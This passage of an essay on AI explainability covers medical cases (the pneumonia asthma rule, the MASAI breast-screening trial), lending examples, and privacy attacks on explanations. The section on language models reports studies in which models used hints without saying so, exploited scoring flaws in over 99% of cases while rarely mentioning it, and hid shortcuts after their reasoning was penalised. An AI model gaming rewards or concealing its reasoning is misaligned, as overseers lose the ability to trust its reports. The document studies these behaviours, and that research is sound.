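These examples show that explanations are useful, but Baker and Xiang claim more than that. In the study of young offenders, counting the wrong predictions for each group would have revealed the disparity without LIME. A tester can calculate the robustness score without knowing anything about a model's internal structure. In another study they cite, training image models to withstand tampering made the heat maps of what influenced those models more sensible, so robustness improved explainability rather than the other way around. If explainability includes every experiment with inputs and outputs, then responsible AI does depend on it, but only because responsible AI depends on testing.

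Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that developers can detect and reduce bias without an explanation of the model. However, this only works for groups that somebody has thought to compare.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a hospital project from the mid-1990s that is better evidence for Baker and Xiang's view. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly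 chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without that treatment.

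An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the danger. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so a low predicted risk for someone with asthma counted as correct. Even if the test had covered only asthma patients, the predictions would have matched the deaths.

Nobody looked inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered the risk. They could have repaired that fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that they didn't know which other patterns needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have done well because of extra care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing its weight for asthma.

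Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. If $p$ is the predicted probability of death, the model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of inputs, and the model includes only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Doctors can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

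The asthma pattern appeared again, and this form makes it easy to correct. A patient whose other terms total −2.2 has a risk of about 10% before the asthma term is added. If the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the risk falls to 7.6%. If doctors change the term to add 0.3 instead, the risk rises to 13%, and the other terms stay the same.

The curves also revealed problems that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. Hospitals had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

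This is a strong argument for reading a model before using it on patients, or at least for training a readable model on the same data to see what it learns. But the rule alarmed only people who already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues warn that even their readable models show correlations, not causes, so a doctor who sees that the curve for chest pain slopes the wrong way still has to find out why.

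### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, but how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue against a general demand for explainable AI. In Buijsman's account, London argues that medicine has often had no theory of why its treatments work, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it may miss diseases in some patients and send others for tests they don't need.

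A plausible explanation can also do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes, because they had a convincing theory of how the disease spread. Clinical trials later showed that women survived just as long after less drastic operations.

London's comparison with medicines supports using an opaque system that has improved results in actual use, but not one that has only predicted past records well. Doctors trust a drug because researchers gave it to some patients and not to others, then compared what happened. The pneumonia networks had not been tested this way. Their high AUC on old records showed that they could predict deaths among patients who received the usual care. A hospital could have used that prediction to find patients who needed more than the usual care, but it could not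 safely have used it to decide who should get the usual care.

Buijsman describes Durán and Jongsma's stricter version of the same position, which they call computational reliabilism. They require good test results and agreement with what experts know. By this standard, a system that gives people a "criminality score" based on photographs of their faces is unreliable even if it tests well, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. The standard would have helped in the asthma case, provided that somebody knew what the network had learned.

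### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation should depend on the harm it can do, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. Parents, for example, expect a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. In Robbins's view, a bank's fraud detector can block a card without an explanation because the customer can confirm the purchase and carry on.

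Another of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. This is too optimistic, since an operator who has worked with the software for a year may listen less carefully and take its silence as a sign that there is no cardiac arrest.

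Robbins is stricter about loans than many supporters of explainable AI. Because refusing a loan requires an explanation, he thinks lenders shouldn't use opaque machine learning to make that decision at all. He doesn't think explainable machine learning solves the problem either. To judge an explanation, somebody must already know which considerations are acceptable, and he argues that they could then write the rules themselves and wouldn't need machine learning.

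But a lender can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. It may be sure that debt is a fair reason for refusal and ethnicity is not, and still need data on past borrowers to decide whether each 1,000 of debt should lower an applicant's score by 2 points or 3. Robbins's dilemma therefore doesn't rule out machine learning that produces a readable points card. His more general point holds, and a lender can apply it by putting much more effort into explaining refusals than into explaining the order in which its website lists savings accounts.

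### Weak explanations in medicine

Even when a decision calls for an explanation, the available methods may not be good enough. Supporters hope that explanations will give health workers confidence in AI, show how it reaches its results and reduce bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can achieve these aims for decisions about individual patients.

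Heat maps for X-rays, also called saliency maps, show how hard it is to explain a network's output. They are meant to colour the parts of an image that most influenced that output. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) tested seven ways of producing them and compared the coloured areas with where human experts located the disease. All seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. A doctor who sees a coloured patch in the wrong part of the lung can't tell whether the network relied on the wrong area or the map misrepresents what the network did. If the patch is in the right place, she still doesn't know what the network detected there.

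Ghassemi argues that people should instead use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks. This is sensible because an auditor can look for patterns across many explanations, whereas a doctor treating one patient has only one, which may be wrong. An auditor who finds that 300 out of a thousand heat maps highlight a hospital's label in the corner of the image has good reason to investigate, even if some of the maps are wrong.

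*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also defends doctors' use of post hoc explanations, arguing that even approximate ones can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Few experiments have tested whether they do so in practice. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, found that researchers had rarely used studies planned in advance to test whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment.

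### When people misuse an accurate system

A person usually makes the final decision using an AI system's output. Buijsman therefore argues that even if results are what matter, as critics of explainability claim, the system's accuracy alone isn't enough to judge it by, because people may rely on it too little or too much.

In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they kept that answer in 72% of cases. Another study found the opposite problem when 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy. Those with the more accurate system spent less time on the task and apparently relied on it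 more.

Explanations have had mixed success in reducing blind reliance on AI systems. When researchers show people scores for how much each input mattered, or counterfactuals describing what would have changed the answer, their decisions improve little or not at all. Buijsman points out that these people don't understand the system any better, so the experiments may show only that the explanations were poor. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations that made the system's answer easier to check, and people then relied on it less blindly. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot whose accuracy later dropped. Those who had seen only its answers relied on it more than those who had also seen explanations, and they kept relying on it after it got worse.

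Most of these experiments involved short tasks with little at stake, so the exact figures may not apply in a hospital or a bank. But the experiments do show that an organisation has to test the system together with the people who use it. A large Swedish trial did this for breast screening.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a commercial AI system could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to the usual double reading or to screening with AI.

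In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These marks showed where to look but not how the system arrived at its score, so the system was opaque in that respect.

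The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment (or within two years of a woman's last screening). Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening. The researchers decided in advance that AI screening would count as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines them with the case counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

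| | Screening with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its target because the top of that range is below 1.20. It didn't establish the 12% reduction reported in headlines, because the results are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

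The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. The other 65 were probably mostly cancers that double reading would have found at a later appointment, or that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell them apart.

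Even so, this is the kind of evidence that the pneumonia networks lacked. The researchers measured what happened to women when radiologists worked with the system, including any tendency to rely on it too much. A Swedish health authority that adopted the same system and procedure could defend its choice without being able to explain a single score. In a 2025 review of the wider debate, Blackman similarly argues against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. In MASAI, the system did not act on its own, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

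### What a trial cannot show

An average over 53,000 women can hide harm to a small group. For example, a feature shared by 2% of participants would occur in about 1,060 women in each study group, and at the usual rate, about two of them would have an interval cancer. If AI doubled the risk for these women, about four would. Chance often produces a difference of that size, so the researchers could not have recognised the harm. They also didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check for harm to particular racial or ethnic groups.

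The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience. A hospital that uses a different scanner, a new version of the software or newly trained radiologists is doing something the trial did not test. Radiologists may also change their habits after several years with a system that is usually right. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead author, therefore calls for "continuous monitoring" wherever health services introduce such systems.

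A larger trial can deal with some of this. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began one in November that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That is more than six times as many women as in MASAI, so the trial could reveal problems in smaller groups if the organisers record who belongs to them.

A trial also reveals harm only after it has happened. If doctors in the 1990s had tested the pneumonia networks by letting them decide who was admitted, the results might have shown too many deaths among asthma patients. A doctor who read the rule could see the danger immediately. This is the best reason to look for an explanation even when a good trial is possible, although an explanation that reveals no problem doesn't prove there is none.

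### The written reasoning of language models

Large language models, which produce text in response to a request, make the question harder because people use them for more tasks than any trial could cover. These models are neural networks with far more adjustable numbers than anyone could follow. But many now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation that other networks lack. A lender could ask one to examine an applicant's bank statements and get a page of clear steps that end in a refusal.

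The page is a faithful explanation only if those steps led to the refusal. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint about the answer and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If a model changed its answer to C, the hint had evidently made the difference, and a faithful account would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

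The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time in most of the settings. Both named models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without writing out any steps. On a task too difficult to solve that way, the text is more likely to reflect what the model did. Written reasoning is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the lender's page mentions the applicant's district, the lender should investigate, but the district may have influenced the result even if the page doesn't mention it.

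Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In its October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

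Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked much better than it had. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same risk would arise if a lender trained a model to write refusal letters that never mention an applicant's district, because the letters could omit the district even if it still influenced the decisions.

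### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of the text it produces. Buijsman describes work in which Anthropic isolated parts of a network that cause particular behaviour. Altering those parts changes the behaviour, but not always as researchers intended, because the parts interact in so many ways.

Anthropic's interpretability team had been trying to explain neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but there has been progress in translating its internal activity into readable text. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on such tools, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough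 to be a primary line of defence.

The change makes sense if the purpose of an explanation is to catch dangerous behaviour. A monitor that recognises signs of deception can be useful even if most of the network remains unexplained, much as the rule about asthma was useful without a full theory of pneumonia. Developers can test the monitor by planting faults in a model and counting how many it finds. This test doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought to plant, which is one reason to keep other safeguards in place.

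### Knowing about the developer

A company can publish a great deal about a model that nobody understands. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large, general-purpose models out of 100 for what they disclose, including training data, computing power and how people use their products. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but part of the drop may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

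The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score does not mean that its engineers can trace how its models produce a particular sentence.

Disclosure is still valuable when an explanation is missing, because it lets outsiders judge the other evidence. A bank that buys a language model to assess loan applications needs to know which languages and countries the developer's tests covered, and whether the developer tested the current version. Some governments now require developers to publish part of this information.

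### What has to take the place of an explanation

The lender with the neural network can't explain exactly how the network arrived at a score of 0.80 for the refused applicant. Whether it can still use the network responsibly depends on what else it does. It should first test the network on recent applicants from the places where it lends, and compare the results with those of its old points card. But a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid, whereas in breast screening a later diagnosis usually reveals a cancer that the radiologist missed. The lender could learn more by accepting a random sample of the people whom the network would refuse, and recording how many repay. If it is unwilling to do that, it has much weaker evidence than the Swedish trial produced, and a greater need for a model it can understand.

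After the launch, the lender should keep comparing refusals and repayments between groups and from month to month, and repeat its tests when prices rise sharply or the software changes. Managers should decide beforehand which results would make them withdraw the network, because otherwise they will be tempted to explain away each bad month.

Human review adds little if the reviewer simply confirms the score. Buijsman proposes giving AI a role in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One health insurer used AI to approve straightforward claims and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without AI. Another system helps doctors investigate sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by suggesting which tests to run. The doctors then base the diagnosis on the test results.

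The lender could copy the insurer. The network would approve applicants with scores below 0.5 and pass the rest to a loan officer, who would not see the score and would apply the points card. The officer would still refuse the applicant with 14 points, but could tell her exactly why. But if the network sent more people from the eastern district to the officer, they would wait longer and face more refusals than people with the same figures elsewhere. An automatic approval can also hurt a borrower who can't afford the loan. The lender would have to monitor for both problems.

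Redress is hardest to provide without reasons. An applicant can still correct a wrong figure, but Buijsman argues that she can't challenge the reasoning behind a refusal if nobody can tell her what it was. The lender should at least offer a new decision by someone who considers her case from the beginning and has the power to reverse the first result, a power that staff lacked in the Robodebt scheme.

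Sometimes a lender or a hospital can't provide these things. It may have no way to learn about its mistakes or too few staff to review cases properly, or its decisions may be impossible to undo. In that case it shouldn't use the opaque system for that purpose, even if the system seems more accurate. The pneumonia researchers faced this choice in the 1990s. They didn't know what else their networks had learned, and a mistake could have killed someone, so they gave up some accuracy and used logistic regression.

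## How explanations can reveal personal data

A lender that explains a loan refusal by citing its rule and the applicant's figures reveals almost nothing about anyone else. Explanations of a neural network trained on past borrowers' records can reveal more, because some methods show those records directly or expose traces of them in the network.

### Showing someone else's file

Explanations that use similar past cases carry the most obvious risk. A loan officer who uses ProtoDash to find earlier applicants like the current one may already have access to the bank's files. But suppose the bank's refusal letter describes the closest match, without naming him, as a 58-year-old self-employed baker in the eastern district who had a monthly income of 1,790 and debts of 11,600 and was also refused. If the district has only one baker of about that age, the applicant now knows the baker's income and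 debts, and that the bank turned him down.

Deleting the occupation and the district would help, though someone who already knew roughly what he earned and owed might still recognise him. The lender could avoid the problem by describing an invented applicant with typical figures, which would probably be just as useful to her.

Other methods select past records by their influence on a decision. They estimate how the model's error on a case $x$ would change if developers had trained it without a particular record $z$:

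$$I_x(z)=L(x,\theta_{-z})-L(x,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $\theta_{-z}$ for the settings it would have had without $z$, and $L$ for the error. The explanation consists of the records with the largest influence, positive or negative.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2020) report in *Exploiting Transparency Measures for Membership Inference* that outsiders can exploit such explanations. Someone who suspects that the baker's record was in the training data can submit his details and see whether the explanation returns his record, since a person's record often strongly influences the answer for that person. If it does, the outsider knows the record was in the training data, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of such attacks, points out. By submitting many cases, an attacker who knew little beforehand could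 recover significant parts of the training data.

Minorities and outliers were more exposed than majority groups. One likely reason is that they share their influence with fewer similar people in the data. For example, the only 90-year-old in a dataset of borrowers may appear in the explanation for every elderly applicant.

### Membership inference

An explanation can reveal personal data even if it shows no records. One risk is membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker usually has the record already and learns only that the developers used it. This matters if the data covers a sensitive group. If a lender trained its model only on people who had been through a debt-relief programme, anyone who can show that someone's record was in the data learns that the person went through one. Membership would reveal almost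 nothing if the data covered every adult in town.

The attack works because a model can behave differently on records it was trained on. If training goes too far, the network learns details specific to individual past borrowers as well as the general pattern, which is called overfitting. Its scores for those borrowers are then close to 0 or 1, and small changes to their files hardly affect those scores.

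Many explanation methods measure exactly that effect. A gradient explanation gives, for each input, how fast the score changes as the input changes. Suppose the baker and his neighbour have nearly identical files, but only the baker's was in the training data. An extra 100 of income might change the baker's score by 0.002 and his neighbour's by 0.05 (illustrative figures), so the numbers in the baker's explanation are smaller and closer together. An attacker can therefore guess that record $x$ was in the training data whenever

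$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi(x))\le\tau$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers in the explanation and $\tau$ is a threshold. To choose $\tau$, the attacker trains models on similar data and sees which threshold best separates the records they learned from and the rest.

In the full study, published in 2021, the same three researchers tried this on six datasets. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

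| Data | Records available | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gradient attack effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 197,324 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 67,330 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 60,000 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 60,000 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 101,766 | 64% | 61% | No |
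| US census | 48,842 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack failed on the last two datasets, where the models performed about as well on new records as on old ones. Overfitting alone wasn't enough for the attack to work, because gradients varied so much between photographs that the variation hid the difference between new and old ones. Even where attacks worked, the 2020 version reports that they were right at most about two times in three.

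The number of inputs also mattered. In tests with artificial data, the size of the gradients had almost no connection with membership when a model had about 100 inputs or fewer. The lender's network has only three inputs, so this particular attack would probably fail. A bank that feeds thousands of card transactions per customer into its model has more reason to worry.

Attackers who used LIME explanations did no better than guessing in any of the 2021 experiments. LIME tests altered copies of the record it is explaining, and many of these are unlike anything in the training data, so the explanation depends less on the exact record. However, these unrealistic copies can also make the explanation less faithful to the model.

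### What later studies changed

LIME no longer looks so safe. Hamdache (2026), in *XposedMIA*, uses its output to estimate how far a record lies from the boundary between acceptance and refusal. If LIME's simple formula is $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and the cut-off is 0.5, the distance is

$$\frac{|g(x)-0.5|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Training tends to push records away from the model's decision boundary, so a large distance suggests that a record was in the training data. Hamdache reports success rates of up to 0.95 from a single explanation, though typical rates are lower. The result shows that an explanation method can withstand one attack but fail against another that uses the same numbers differently.

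Counterfactual explanations reveal this distance more directly, because they name a nearby file that would have had a different result. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including one by Pawelczyk and colleagues on counterfactuals. With data on home equity loans, an attacker who wrongly identified 1% of non-members as members could correctly identify 5.13% of members. In several tests on other data, the attack performed about as well as guessing.

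The danger of an attack that correctly identifies 5.13% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members depends on whom the attacker tests. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker would name 51 people correctly and 10 wrongly. Among 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, the attacker would name 51 correctly and 990 wrongly, so most of the people named would not be members. The threat is greater when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone is a member.

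A bank deciding whether to offer explanations needs to know how much they add to what its predictions already reveal. Oksuz and colleagues call this marginal leakage. If $M$ is the success of an attack, then

$$\Delta=M(\text{prediction and explanation})-M(\text{prediction only})$$

with the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts held constant. In the tests by Shokri and colleagues, gradients added no significant information once the attacker could see the model's full set of scores. By contrast, Ezzeddine and colleagues found that adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brain recordings from 58% to 77%. Liu and colleagues reported strong attacks with seven explanation methods, but a version of their attack without explanations also did much better than older ones, so explanations deserve only part of the blame.

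*DeepLeak* is harder to interpret. In it, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported. But when they first trained the attack on members and non-members from the same kind of data, it barely worked. At a false accusation rate of 0.1%, it caught between 0.07% and 0.52% of members, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

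The stronger results came from an attack trained with non-members from a different kind of data, and the attacker also had part of the real training set. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore come from telling two kinds of image apart. An attacker trying to distinguish the baker from his neighbour could not rely on that difference.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting. The risk depends on the model, the data and what the attacker already knows, so a bank can't rely on a rule that bans SHAP and allows LIME.

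### The applicant's own record

An explanation can also reveal personal data about the person who receives it. Suppose the lender uses its points card and sends the refused applicant a SHAP chart that compares her with a typical applicant. The typical applicant has an income of 2,500, debts of 5,000 and no missed payments. The chart shows −7 points for income and −14 for debts. She posts it online to ask for advice but leaves out her actual figures.

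Anyone who has the card and knows the baseline can work them out. For a formula that adds up weighted inputs,

$$x_i=b_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

where $b_i$ is the typical applicant's figure, $\phi_i$ is the contribution in the chart and $w_i$ is the weight. The card gives 1 point per 100 of income, so −7 points means 700 less than 2,500, or 1,800. It takes away 2 points per 1,000 of debt, so −14 points means 7,000 more than 5,000, or 12,000. Because the card counts only full hundreds and thousands, her income could be up to 99 higher and her debts up to 999 higher.

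Attackers can also use the explanations of more complicated models to approximate private data. In a study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, Luo and colleagues recovered private inputs from the explanations of Google, Microsoft and IBM services, usually with more success on neural networks than on other models. Duddu and Boutet inferred characteristics such as race or sex from explanations, even when the model had never received them, because other inputs served as proxies. Zhao et al. (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, used explanations to reconstruct private images.

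The applicant's chart may reveal her income even if her record was not in the training data. The lender should therefore protect the chart as carefully as her bank statements, limiting who can open it and how long it stays on file. She should also know about this risk before she posts the chart.

### Differential privacy

To protect the people in the training data, developers can add random noise to what they release. Differential privacy defines how much protection the noise must give. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, let $A$ be a procedure that turns data into a result with some randomness, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

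$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every such pair $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$. One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0$, the factor is about 1.65. An attacker who initially sees a 50% chance that the baker's record was in the data can't become more than about 62% sure (1.65/(1 + 1.65) ≈ 0.62). This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however clever the attack is, a guarantee that testing against today's attacks can't provide.

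Suppose the lender's explanation includes an average, such as the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. Each of the $n$ records contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker may know $n$. Changing one record can move the average by at most $1/n$. The lender then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale has to be

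$$b=\frac{1/n}{\varepsilon}$$

At any particular result, changing one record then alters the probability density by a factor of at most $e^{(1/n)/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition demands.

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the noise scale is 0.02 for 100 records and 0.2 for 10. The noise stays within three times the scale about 95% of the time. If the true share is 0.70, the lender will usually report between 0.64 and 0.76 for a group of 100. For a group of 10, the same range is 0.10 to 1.30, though a share can't exceed 1. The lender can replace any result above 1 with 1 without weakening the privacy, but the applicant still learns almost nothing from the number.

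### Why small groups get the least accurate explanations

An average over 10 people is less reliable than one over 100 because chance affects small groups more, and privacy noise widens the gap. If 70% of people like her repay in the long run, the typical random error (standard deviation) in the share of a group that repays is about 0.05 for 100 borrowers and 0.14 for 10. The privacy noise is typically 0.03 for the larger group, which adds little to the error, and 0.28 for the smaller group, where it is the main source of error.

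The lender could give the small group equally accurate figures by raising $\varepsilon$ to 5 for that group, bringing the scale back down to 0.02. But an attacker could then become more than 99% sure that someone's record was in the data. This would weaken protection for the people who need it most, since minorities and outliers can be the easiest to expose.

Some groups may get worse explanations even without noise. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a simple explanation model that imitates a disease classifier well on average but fits one sex worse than the other. A lender that adds noise should check the quality of its explanations for each group before and after adding it, because an overall average would mostly reflect the largest groups.

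If the lender answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, the applicant can average the answers and remove much of the noise. Ten answers at $\varepsilon=0.5$ can add up to a total $\varepsilon$ of 5, so the lender has to limit the total across all answers. This limit is called a privacy budget. The lender can also save the first noisy answer and give it again when the question is repeated.

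### What the protection costs

*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020; final version 2022) applies differential privacy to explanations similar to LIME's. The method uses a set of existing records to fit its formula in many small steps, adding noise at each one. It saves privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations of similar cases. In the experiments, roughly the first hundred explanations used most of the budget, and cases with few neighbours in the data used more than cases with many.

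With millions of records, quality fell only slightly. On film reviews, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the private explanation shared an average of 3.9 of its five most important words with LIME's. Tightening privacy to $\varepsilon=0.01$ made the explanation's error about six times as large for reviews and faces and 22 times as large for census records. The error was largest for faces, which had only 12,156 images of 2,304 pixels each. Patel and colleagues prove a bound on the error that falls with more records and rises with more inputs.

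This noise protects the records used to fit the explanation. To protect the training data more fully, developers can train the model with differential privacy, and any explanation computed only from that model has the same guarantee. The drawback of this approach is much easier to see. The table's second column assumes an attacker who starts at 50% and ignores the tiny $\delta$.

| Privacy parameter of the model | Most an attacker can be sure of membership | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on faces |
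|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% | 51% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 81% | 80% |
| No differential privacy | No limit | 83.6% | 84.3% |

The model with the strongest protection was barely better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. At a privacy value of 10, the models kept most of their accuracy, but the guarantee allows an attacker near certainty. Real attacks usually achieve far less than the guarantee allows, so a value of 10 may still help in practice, but a bank couldn't cite the guarantee as proof of privacy. The explanations also got worse as the models got noisier, because it is hard to describe a model that answers almost at random with a simple formula.

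Newer methods are designed to protect privacy with smaller trade-offs. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) combines groups of decision trees trained with privacy protections and a search for settings that balance several aims. Ben Hmida and colleagues leave the model unchanged and alter the explanation by capping extreme values, removing very small ones and adding noise. This reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness below 3.3%. They measured usefulness by how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly, so the figure doesn't show whether people understood the altered explanations as well as the originals. The method has no formal guarantee, and a new attack might get around it.

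Even a perfect guarantee for the training data would not protect the applicant who posted her chart, because her record was the input to the model. Oksuz and colleagues point out that private training doesn't cover the input.

### When privacy is a reason to withhold an explanation

Privacy is often a reason to tell people more about how their own data is used. The lender still counts a loan that the refused applicant has repaid, and she can't find this out unless it shows her the debts it recorded. The baker may want to know whether the bank used his old application to train its network, and an attacker would try to infer the same thing. The bank can tell the baker without telling the attacker, as long as it checks who is asking.

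A fixed published rule needs no privacy protection if a manager chose the limits of 2,000 and 10,000 without using anyone's data. If a program learned the rule from borrowers' data, publishing it may reveal some of that data. For example, a large decision tree could have a branch that applies to only one borrower and therefore describes him. Naretto and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues also review, found that a readable surrogate model can reveal more about whose data was used for training than the black box it imitates. The lender can reduce this risk by requiring every branch to cover, say, at least 50 borrowers.

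Once the rule is public, an explanation that uses only the rule and the applicant's own figures leaks no additional personal data, because anyone with those figures could already have worked it out. A SHAP chart might still leak personal data if its baseline is a real person's record or the average of a small group.

Withholding explanations doesn't always protect people. Zhao et al. improved their reconstructions of personal data even for models that offered no explanations, by using explanations of a substitute model. If a bank publishes precise scores but refuses to explain them on privacy grounds, the scores may reveal more personal data than the explanations would have.

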